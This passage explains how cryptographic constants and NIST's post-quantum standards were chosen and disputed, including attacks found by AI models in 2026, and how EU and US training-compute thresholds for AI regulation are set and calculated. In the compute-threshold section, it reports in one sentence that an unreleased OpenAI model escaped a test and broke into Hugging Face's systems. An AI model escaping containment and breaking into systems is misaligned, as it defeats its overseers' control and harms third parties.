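Whoever chooses the constants can avoid unexplained seeds by using a public rule to derive them, such as hashing the digits of π. Others can repeat the calculation, and the chooser has no control over the digits of π.

Generating a constant by hashing a seed is better evidence against some kinds of back door than others. For Q in Dual_EC_DRBG, it would have been very strong evidence. If P is already fixed and Q comes out of a hash function, whoever picks the seed does not know d and would have to break elliptic-curve cryptography to find it. Trying a million seeds would not help, so even an unexplained seed would have been enough. This is why the NSA's refusal to use this method is so damaging.

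The same method proves much less for a curve, because the chooser can search for a rule that gives a weak result. *Standardization for the black hat* (Bernstein, 2016) presents joint work on this kind of manipulation, called BADA55, including a mock white paper that advises a saboteur on curve standards.

An invented example shows how the freedom adds up. Suppose the chooser can plausibly pick from:

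- 32 well-known numbers, such as π, e and √2
- 8 hash functions
- 16 ways of writing the number as bytes
- 16 ways of stretching the hash to the required length
- 16 versions of the tests that a curve must pass.

Multiplying these gives 32 × 8 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 1,048,576 different rules. The chooser can try them all in private and publish one that produces a curve with the one-in-a-million weakness. Readers could reproduce every step of the derivation from √2 but would not see the million rules that the chooser rejected.

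A public rule still narrows the choice. In this example the chooser has about a million options, whereas a chooser using unexplained seeds can try as many as computing time allows. A rule with fewer arbitrary steps narrows the choice further, and critics can ask about each remaining step. But how many alternatives were plausible is a matter of judgement, so two honest reviewers may disagree about how much freedom the chooser had.

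Publishing the selection rule before anyone knows the random input offers better protection, because the chooser then cannot try different rules to see which curve each one gives. Felten recommended that NIST first describe precisely which curves it would accept, then pick seeds in a public process that was demonstrably random. He also suggested that NIST recommend the new curves but still allow the old ones, because so much existing equipment depends on them.

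## Post-quantum encryption standards and their disputed security levels

NIST's search for encryption that can withstand quantum computers was the first large test of the openness it promised after Dual_EC_DRBG. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve the problems that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption depend on. Web connections have relied on both for decades. Nobody has built such a computer, but an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it once one exists. AES is in much less danger because the best general quantum attack on a cipher still has to search for the key, though in fewer steps.

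### The 2016 call and its five categories

In December 2016 NIST invited designs for digital signatures and for key encapsulation, in which one side uses the other's public key to send it a fresh secret key. As with AES, NIST accepted open submissions and invited public attacks on them, but it expected to standardise several designs so that one mathematical discovery would not break them all.

NIST defined five security categories by comparison with AES and standard hash functions. It did not want to state the required security in bits because nobody could predict how fast or expensive quantum computers would be.

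| Category | Breaking the design must be at least as hard as | NIST's estimate for an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | finding an AES-128 key | 2^143 gates |
| 2 | finding a collision in a 256-bit hash | 2^146 gates |
| 3 | finding an AES-192 key | 2^207 gates |
| 4 | finding a collision in a 384-bit hash | 2^210 gates |
| 5 | finding an AES-256 key | 2^272 gates |

A gate here is one elementary logic operation. NIST estimated that testing one of the 2^128 possible AES-128 keys takes about 2^15 gates, so testing all of them takes about 2^143 gates, the figure in the first row.

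This kind of comparison avoids forecasts about future hardware, which had caused so much trouble in the argument over DES. But to place a design in a category, someone still has to estimate the resources needed to break it in the same units as those needed to break AES, and NIST did not settle on one unit. It wanted attacks to require comparable resources under every measure it considered relevant in practice. Two reviewers may put the same design in different categories if one counts only logic operations and the other also counts the work of fetching data from memory.

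### Rainbow and SIKE

NIST received 82 submissions by the deadline of 30 November 2017 and accepted 69 as complete. It narrowed these to 26 in January 2019, and to seven finalists and eight alternates in July 2020.

Rainbow, a design from 2005, was one of the three signature finalists. In February 2022, five months before NIST announced its choices, Ward Beullens of IBM Research described an attack that recovered a secret key for a category 1 parameter set in about 53 hours on a laptop.

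SIKE, a key encapsulation scheme based on an idea from 2011, lasted slightly longer. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it for another round of study. By the end of the month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core, using a theorem from 1997. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on live web traffic in 2019, but combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the traffic.

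Public review exposed the weaknesses in Rainbow and SIKE before NIST standardised either scheme, but only because the project was slow. NIST chose the AES winner three years after the formal call. At that pace, it would have chosen its post-quantum winners by the end of 2019, when both schemes still appeared secure. Each lasted more than a decade before a serious break, so a long record of survival is weaker evidence of security than it seems.

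### ML-KEM and ML-DSA

In July 2022 NIST chose Kyber for key encapsulation and three schemes, including Dilithium, for signatures. After public comment on drafts, it published Kyber as ML-KEM (FIPS 203) and Dilithium as ML-DSA (FIPS 204) in August 2024.

Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In ML-KEM, the secret s is a list of k polynomials with 256 small coefficients each. The public key contains a k-by-k table A of random polynomials, along with

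t = As + e,

where e is another list of polynomials with small random coefficients. Without e, anyone could recover s by solving simultaneous equations. The small errors spoil that method, and the best known attacks instead have to find an unusually short vector in a lattice with hundreds of dimensions.

| Parameter set | Size of table A | Claimed category | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext or signature (bytes) |
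|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2 × 2 | 1 | 800 | 768 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 × 3 | 3 | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 4 × 4 | 5 | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 6 × 5 | 3 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 8 × 7 | 5 | 2,592 | 4,627 |

The ring degree n, the number of coefficients in each polynomial, is 256 in every row. Fixing it lets engineers reuse the same fast arithmetic for all the parameter sets, but security then increases only in large steps. A user who wants slightly more security than ML-KEM-512 offers has to move up to ML-KEM-768.

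ML-KEM spread quickly. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers support it, and that Signal and iMessage use it. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, reported that 73 per cent of browser connections to its network used post-quantum encryption, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026).

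### How hard it is to break Kyber-512

Before NIST standardized Kyber-512 as ML-KEM-512, cryptographers argued about whether it reached security category 1. The best attacks on it use sieving. The attacker fills a database with lattice vectors, looks for pairs that lie close together, and replaces them with their differences, which are shorter. Repeating this eventually produces vectors short enough to reveal the secret.

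Kyber's designers estimated that breaking Kyber-512 would take about 2^151 bit operations, with an uncertainty of up to 16 bits either way. An improved attack in 2022 lowered the estimate to about 2^137, below NIST's target of 2^143. The designers conceded that Kyber-512 might fall a few bits short of AES-128 by this count, but said the count ignored memory.

They had a point, because the database would hold roughly 2^83 vectors, more data than all the world's computers could store, and fetching data from a memory that large would be slow. A search for an AES key needs almost no memory. In late 2022 NIST cited several published estimates of how much harder memory access makes the attack, ranging from about 20 to 40 bits. It attributed the 40-bit estimate to the designers of NTRU Prime, a rival lattice scheme, who included Daniel J. Bernstein.

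Bernstein objected in October 2023 on NIST's public mailing list, in the thread *Re: Kyber security level?*. He wrote that his team had said no such thing and that NIST had misused its numbers. These are the figures in dispute:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Iterations of the attack on Kyber-512, by a simplified count | 2^118 |
| Target for category 1 | 2^143 |
| Bit operations in the attack, with free memory access | 2^151 |
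| Cost with memory access, scaled down from NTRU Prime's estimate | 2^154 |
| 2^151 with another 40 bits for memory access | 2^191 |

Bernstein argued that NIST had multiplied two costs that it should have added. Each iteration involves some computation and some memory access, so its cost is the sum of the two. On the figures above, computation accounts for about 2^33 per iteration (151 − 118 = 33) and memory access for about 2^36 (154 − 118 = 36):

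2^118 × (2^33 + 2^36) ≈ 2^154.

Memory access then adds only about 3 bits to the 2^151. Adding 40 bits amounts to assuming that every bit operation needs its own database access.

Ray Perlner of NIST replied that 151 and 154 are not comparable. The 151 includes practical complications, such as the number of times the attacker has to run the sieve, while the 154 starts from the simplified count of 2^118 and omits them. Many of the omitted factors also increase the work of memory access, since running the sieve more often means fetching more data. He instead compared 154 with 118, which attributes 36 bits, or "about 40", to memory access.

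So the disagreement comes down to one unknown. Of the 33 bits between 118 and 151, let x be the number that also increase the cost of memory access. The total cost is then roughly

2^151 + 2^(154 + x).

Setting x to 0 gives Bernstein's 2^154, and setting it to 33 gives 2^187, close to the 2^191 that he called unsupported. Perlner was "quite certain" that the answer was well above 2^154, but wrote that NIST had not done the full analysis. He did not defend 2^191 as accurate, and thought attackers could probably rearrange the attack to use memory more efficiently.

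Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer at the University of Michigan, sided with NIST and called Bernstein's accusation "categorically incorrect", but he had not seen a detailed calculation of the effect and said it would be good to have one. Oscar Smith, another participant, assumed that each iteration took 2^25 gates of computation and 2^30 of memory access, calculated that memory access added only 5 bits, and asked for the correct figures. NIST had already announced that it would stop participating in the thread.

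Perlner and Peikert make a good case that 2^154 is too low. Bernstein is right that adding 40 bits to 2^151 requires showing that nearly all of those operations involve distant memory. Their disagreement may not affect the security category, because memory has to add only 6 bits to raise the newer estimate of 2^137 to the target. But further improvements to the attack could use up that margin, and outsiders could not recalculate the margin because NIST had defended its conclusion without publishing a full calculation.

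Some engineers thought the dispute was irrelevant. John Mattsson of Ericsson wrote that an attack needing impossible amounts of memory was no threat, even if it put Kyber-512 a few bits below AES-128. He wanted Kyber-512 because its 800-byte key leaves room for other data in an internet packet of about 1,300 bytes, while the next larger key nearly fills the packet. He also noted that the 2016 call had asked only for security "comparable to" that of AES-128, and said Bernstein should have disclosed in his blog post that he had designed competing schemes. Bernstein wanted NIST to drop Kyber-512, but NIST kept it and still assigns it to category 1.

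### The records lawsuits

Bernstein also tried to find out how NIST had made its decisions. *Newer records regarding NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (Bernstein, 2023) describes six earlier requests under the Freedom of Information Act. One, from June 2021, asked for all communications between NIST and the NSA about the post-quantum project and had produced nothing after eight months. In March 2022 he asked for the project's full records, and by his account NIST released none until he sued about six months later.

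Bernstein filed another request in January 2023, for records made since then, including NIST's discussions with the Kyber team about Kyber-512. NIST found the request in a junk-mail folder three weeks later. The agency promised to release documents in batches, and Bernstein sued again.

The records eventually included some of the NSA's input. *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, a summary from the requester's side, quotes or describes several documents. According to *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*:

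- The membership list of NIST's "Post Quantum Cryptography Team" contained more people from the NSA than from NIST.
- NIST had at least two meetings with NSA staff on its calendar for January 2016, and Dustin Moody of NIST wrote that he "appreciated the feedback" from its "NSA friends".
- In February 2018 the NSA sent NIST a document that praised lattice schemes as well studied.
- Morgan Stern of the NSA supplied a sentence claiming that NewHope, another lattice scheme, was never more secure than Kyber "in a technical sense". Nearly the same words appeared in NIST's explanation of why it had dropped NewHope.

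Bernstein's side reads these documents as proof that the NSA secretly steered NIST towards lattices and Kyber, and that NIST cared more about its reputation than about security. NIST says it alone made the decisions, using public information. In 2020 it described the NSA's role as reviewing a report and giving minor editorial feedback.

That description is hard to reconcile with Stern's sentence, which was a technical reason for preferring one candidate to another. NIST had promised in 2016 to acknowledge contributions that significantly affected a standard, so it should have identified the source of the argument in its report. But the sentence may not have been decisive, because NIST also objected that NewHope had no parameter set for category 3. The membership list is even weaker evidence, because it does not show who made the team's decisions.

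None of these documents describes a weakness in Kyber. Bernstein himself considers a back door in Kyber less plausible than the NSA favouring schemes weak enough for it to break. The NSA requires the largest parameter sets, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, for US national security systems, so it has a reason to want those sets to be strong. That reason doesn't apply to ML-KEM-512.

### Attacks found by AI models in July 2026

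Until 2026, human researchers had found the important attacks on NIST's candidates. On 28 July Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a stronger attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a further standard. HAWK had been open to public review for about three years. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

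The model also sped up an attack on a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. Cryptographers had already attacked seven rounds by 2000, so the new attack was faster but did not break more rounds. Anthropic said that neither result threatened any system in use.

Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. If models start to produce many such claims, standards bodies could find themselves without enough people to check them.

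### The lattice papers and the review group

In late November, rumours spread that AI companies had found ways to break widely used encryption. A website for a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, appeared on 28 and 29 November. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) describes the group as 21 cryptographers, serving in a personal capacity, who advise on how to disclose and respond to a break. The group had not explained how it would choose cases, and it claimed no formal authority.

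The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) lists Peikert, Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and three MIT researchers among the group's members. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography's Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) adds Nadia Heninger and Vadim Lyubashevsky. The group is independent of Anthropic, but not all its members are neutral about the standards. Lyubashevsky helped design Kyber and Dilithium, and Peikert had defended NIST's view of Kyber-512. People expert enough to judge a lattice attack quickly will often have such ties.

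Anthropic published its four papers on 30 November, two weeks after it sent drafts to several members of the group and to the US government for review. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure of lattices like those in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The designers of those standards had used that structure to make keys smaller and calculations faster. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the other three papers strengthened the case for lattices without that structure.

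The review group published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It found that the new attack would take vastly more work against the actual standards than the best previous attacks, which are themselves far from practical. Even against the smallest parameter sets, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The group used AI models to help estimate the work required, and its assessment gives the bound without the calculation.

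The attack matters because its running time grows more slowly with the ring degree n than that of earlier attacks. For a fixed number k of polynomials, the running time is about n^(c log n), where c is a constant. With base-2 logarithms, this equals 2^(c(log n)^2), so doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent only from 64c to 81c. In earlier attacks, the exponent grows roughly in proportion to n, so doubling n roughly doubles it.

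The next table compares the two kinds of growth. It uses 118 as the exponent of the older attack at n = 256 and an invented value of 20 for c, which is consistent with the group's bound. The computation needed for real attacks would differ.

| Ring degree n | Older kind of attack | New kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^118 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^472 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^1,888 | 2^2,880 |
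| 8,192 | 2^3,776 | 2^3,380 |
| 16,384 | 2^7,552 | 2^3,920 |

In this example, the new attack becomes faster somewhere between n = 4,096 and n = 8,192. ML-KEM stays far below that range because its larger parameter sets keep n at 256 and increase k instead. Increasing k also makes the new attack slower, since the attack's exponent grows with k.

This reassurance depends on c staying large. If researchers reduced it from 20 to 1, the formula would give 2^64 at n = 256, though it omits other factors that would add to the work required. The review group expects improvements soon but considers it an open question whether they will make the standards any easier to break. Anthropic said it had lost some long-term confidence in structured lattices but still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

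The new algorithm works on power-of-two cyclotomics, the family of polynomial rings that Kyber and Dilithium both use. The designers of NTRU Prime had avoided cyclotomic rings because they feared that someone would find a way to exploit the extra structure. The result does not settle the argument between Bernstein and NIST, which is about memory costs.

The review group recommended that organisations:

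- continue moving to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break today's methods with far fewer resources than the new attack needs
- choose the highest security level that each application can support
- combine schemes based on different mathematics, as Google and Cloudflare had done with SIKE
- build systems in which they can replace an algorithm quickly.

It also urged NIST to standardise more public-key schemes with different designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST had already chosen HQC, which uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. Finally, the group asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. IBM had withheld this kind of information about DES at the NSA's request.

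Ryan, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, advised existing users to do nothing yet. He thought hurried changes to keys or algorithms were more likely to expose data than the new attack was. NIST had made no statement by 1 December, and Ryan expected the assessment to take weeks or months.

### The agencies' warning of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic's release, the NSA issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The agencies wrote that AI companies had reported discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". They did not name the systems, but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release the same day, the NSA spoke of a "significant threat" and told operators of national security systems to speed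 up their move to post-quantum encryption, as CBS News reported in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

It was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA referred to several companies and left its guidance on the lattice standards unchanged. The agencies' wording also fits the papers poorly, because the review group had found no practical effect on the standards in use.

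Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that night that his company had received a briefing and could not share all the details. He advised people to assume that any system using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He also said the briefing was unrelated to Anthropic's papers, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. Cloudflare moved its own deadline for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027.

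Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to authorise payments, fell by as much as 14 per cent after Prince's posts, although its price had already been dropping. Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, reported that cryptographers thought the danger might be overstated. Neither the cryptographers nor the people selling bitcoin had a published attack to examine.

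In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several widely used methods that it had not approved for national security systems, but it did not claim that anyone had broken them. For systems that cannot be upgraded yet, it suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. This would be strange advice if the agency knew of a practical attack on RSA at every key length, though it would be compatible with an attack that threatens only shorter keys. The advice about RSA is not evidence about the security of elliptic curves.

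The agencies may have had good reason to withhold the details. Replacing encryption takes years, and even naming a vulnerable algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But because the agencies gave no algorithm, key length or estimate of the work an attacker would need, no one else could judge how urgent their instruction was. With the lattice result, by contrast, researchers could read the papers, question the review group's estimate of the work required and try to improve the attack.

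As of 3 December, neither the agencies nor the companies had said publicly which algorithms were affected. Two members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI, NIST and other agencies on whether advanced AI could break encryption, MeriTalk reported. They made the request on 30 November, hours before Anthropic published its papers.

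## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

The European Union's AI Act, which binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, sets a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. American lawmakers chose a threshold ten times as high, 10^26 FLOP. Both thresholds are public, but checking whether a model exceeds them requires details of its training that developers mostly keep private.

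### How Europe arrived at 10^25

Neither the Commission's original 2021 proposal nor the position the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 had a compute threshold. Negotiators added one in closed talks late that year. Algolia's *Article 52a* reproduces a draft from before the final renumbering of the articles, which already sets the threshold at 10^25.

The legislators published their reasons in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's official online copy, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for an "initial threshold" that changes with the technology. It contains no calculation and doesn't mention 10^25. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the threshold was meant to capture the most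 advanced models, and that training one that large cost an estimated tens of millions of euros. This tells us roughly who was above the threshold in 2024, but not why legislators chose 10^25 over 10^24 or 10^26.

The Commission was more open about a lower threshold that it set itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and the figure is only indicative. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission said it raised the number because some of its reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think the law should cover.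 It listed eight models with its estimates, from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and showed the arithmetic but withheld the models' names. Readers can therefore repeat the calculations but have to guess which models they describe.

The lack of a derivation for the 10^25 threshold is weak evidence of dishonesty, because only two or three powers of ten were plausible. By comparison, the NSA could have tried millions of seeds for NIST's elliptic curves. Even so, moving the threshold by one power of ten changes which companies have legal duties, so companies and their governments have a reason to lobby over it.

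### The American figure of 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined other technical conditions. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and did not explain how either number was chosen. By outside estimates, no model had then reached 10^26, so the order was aimed at the next generation, while the European threshold was just below the largest models of the time.

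President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule. California's legislature still used the order's compute threshold in SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's used it in the RAISE Act. Neither statute includes a rationale for the figure. Lawmakers most likely kept it because they and developers already knew it from the federal order.

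| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Legal status | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | binding | notice to the Commission, risk assessment and mitigation, model evaluations, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | revoked | reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | binding since January 2026 | a public report on each new model, incident reports |
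| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | binding from January 2027 | duties similar to California's |

In Europe, a model above the threshold also loses the Act's exemptions for open-source models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

In California, a developer must publish a safety framework and send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer with less revenue has fewer duties, even if it trains the same model.

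A model that crosses the threshold may still fall outside the Act, because the EU's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, applies this to the OpenAI model that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems last summer. OpenAI had not released the model, so it is debatable whether the Act's duties applied. The Commission partly addresses this in its guidelines by treating a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expecting developers to assess risks from then on. But the guidelines apply to models that a company intends to sell or offer in the EU, and it may never intend to do either with an internal research model.

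### Calculating a model's training compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute (C) from two numbers:

C ≈ 6ND.

N is the number of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model. AI researchers also call weights parameters, but these are unrelated to the parameters of a standard. D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model processes in training. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight.

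A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is more than three times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real model of about this size. The Austrian regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

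The second method calculates compute from hardware use. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a chip that can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed. About 20,000 of these chips would take six weeks to train the 400-billion-weight model. A developer or inspector with both sets of records can check one result against the other.

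If N is the total number of weights, the formula 6ND works only for dense models, which use all their weights on every token. Many newer models use a small fraction of their weights for each token, so N should include only those. If our model used 40 billion of its 400 billion weights at a time, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. An outsider who knew only its total number of weights would overestimate its compute tenfold.

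### What goes into the total

The AI Act counts cumulative compute, which includes compute used to improve a model after its main training run. The European Commission's guidelines list exceptions, but as a general rule the Commission asks developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The exceptions can determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it.

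For a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, trained on 14 trillion tokens, the formula gives 8.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The table shows how various additions would change the total. It assumes that the model generates its own synthetic (machine-made) text, which takes about 2N operations per token, and that the 14 trillion tokens already include any synthetic text used in training.

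| What the developer also does | FLOP added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model on 100 billion more tokens | 6 × 10^22 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| Generates 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, uses the best tenth and keeps it all private | 2 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Does the same but makes all the text public | 0 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Uses reinforcement learning on 3 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts at tasks | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
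| Trains the model to imitate a larger one that took 10^26 FLOP to train | 0 for the larger model's training | 8.4 × 10^24 |

The second and third rows describe the same model, but it crosses the threshold only if the developer keeps the synthetic text private. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may not be able to distinguish it from other public text. That reason is sensible when someone else generated the text, but weak when the developer generated it and knows exactly how much compute that took.

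In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. The Commission's annex on counting compute doesn't name this method, so the fourth row applies the annex's general rule, with 2N operations per token to generate the attempts and 6N to learn from them. Developers can leave out the compute used to train any separate model that scores the attempts.

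Training one model to imitate another, as in the last row, is called distillation. The smaller model can acquire some of the larger one's ability, but the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller model's total. The developer would still have to count the compute used to generate private training text with the larger model. To address this gap, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The governor later negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

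SB 53 has a shorter counting rule. It adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run, and Huxiu sees this as a step towards regulating the training process itself. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. It covers integer as well as floating-point operations. The EU Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines its unit as an operation "involving floating-point numbers". A developer could therefore get different totals for the same model in California and Europe.

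Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that limit is 1.2 × 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Most fine-tuning falls far short of either number, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a way to protect innovation.

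The Commission also accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could report 8.4 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.09 × 10^25. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold.

### Changing the number or contesting the result

The Commission can change the European threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a set period. The Act requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

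The Commission has been considering a change to the threshold since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), who covers EU technology policy for MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The EU amended other parts of the Act that summer, but the threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

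A developer can also contest the result for its own model. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and allows it to argue in the same notice that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results or forecasts. Safety measures don't count, because the Commission regards them as managing a risk that the model still poses. The developer's duties apply while it waits for an answer.

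This route may get easier with time. The Act reserves the systemic-risk classification for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts that this standard changes over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the most advanced in 2023. In late 2026, its developer could make a reasonable case that it no longer is, although its training compute is still twice the threshold.

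The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the number of weights, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Six months after designation, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

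Outsiders have one formal way to start this process. Under *Article 90*, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the European Commission a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" this and can rely on information it gathered itself. The Commission doesn't have to act on the alert.

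In California, only the legislature can change the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 53. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. Until the legislature passes an amendment, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the definition and one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 falls within it, regardless of how capable either is.

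### Whether compute is a good guide to danger

Regulators favor compute thresholds mainly because compute can be estimated early. Companies reserve chips months ahead, so they can usually tell before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold. Capabilities can't be tested until a model exists, and the legislators acknowledged in the recital that some may become clear only after release. Compute is also simple to estimate. The Commission chose it for the 10^23 guideline partly because small firms need a test they can easily apply to themselves.

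Defenders of a compute threshold can treat it as a filter that selects models for expensive testing, and rely on the tests to identify the dangerous ones. They don't need to claim that compute itself measures danger. Some false alarms are acceptable, particularly when developers can contest them, but missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold is a more serious failure.

Such failures become more likely as training gets more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 using about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth as much. The estimate used data up to 2023, and the rate may have changed since.

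At the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion weights per token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as leading closed models from the United States. The company had an interest in favorable results, but it published the model's weights, so others could run their own tests.

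Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when people use it. A model often does better on a hard problem when it spends longer on it, with no extra training. The same model can therefore be more capable for a user with more computing power, and neither threshold reflects this.

The threshold is catching more models than intended. In 2024 the Commission said that only a handful of companies developed systemic-risk models, but Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Many of those models will be ordinary by current standards.

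The two problems call for opposite changes. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt many of the ordinary models, as France and Germany want, but would leave an efficient and dangerous model even further below it. Lowering the threshold would catch more efficient models, but also many harmless ones. I don't think any single number can fix both problems, so the Commission's power to designate individual models matters more than the argument over the threshold. But that power helps only if the Commission uses it, and LexisNexis listed the systemic-risk criteria among the work the Commission had put off.

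### What outsiders can estimate

To check a model against either threshold, an outsider needs either the number of weights and training tokens, or the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Anyone can count the weights of an openly released model, but usually only the developer can supply the number of tokens. An outsider normally has neither number for a closed model. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes that developers have not officially published exact figures for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, so the circulating figures are estimates.

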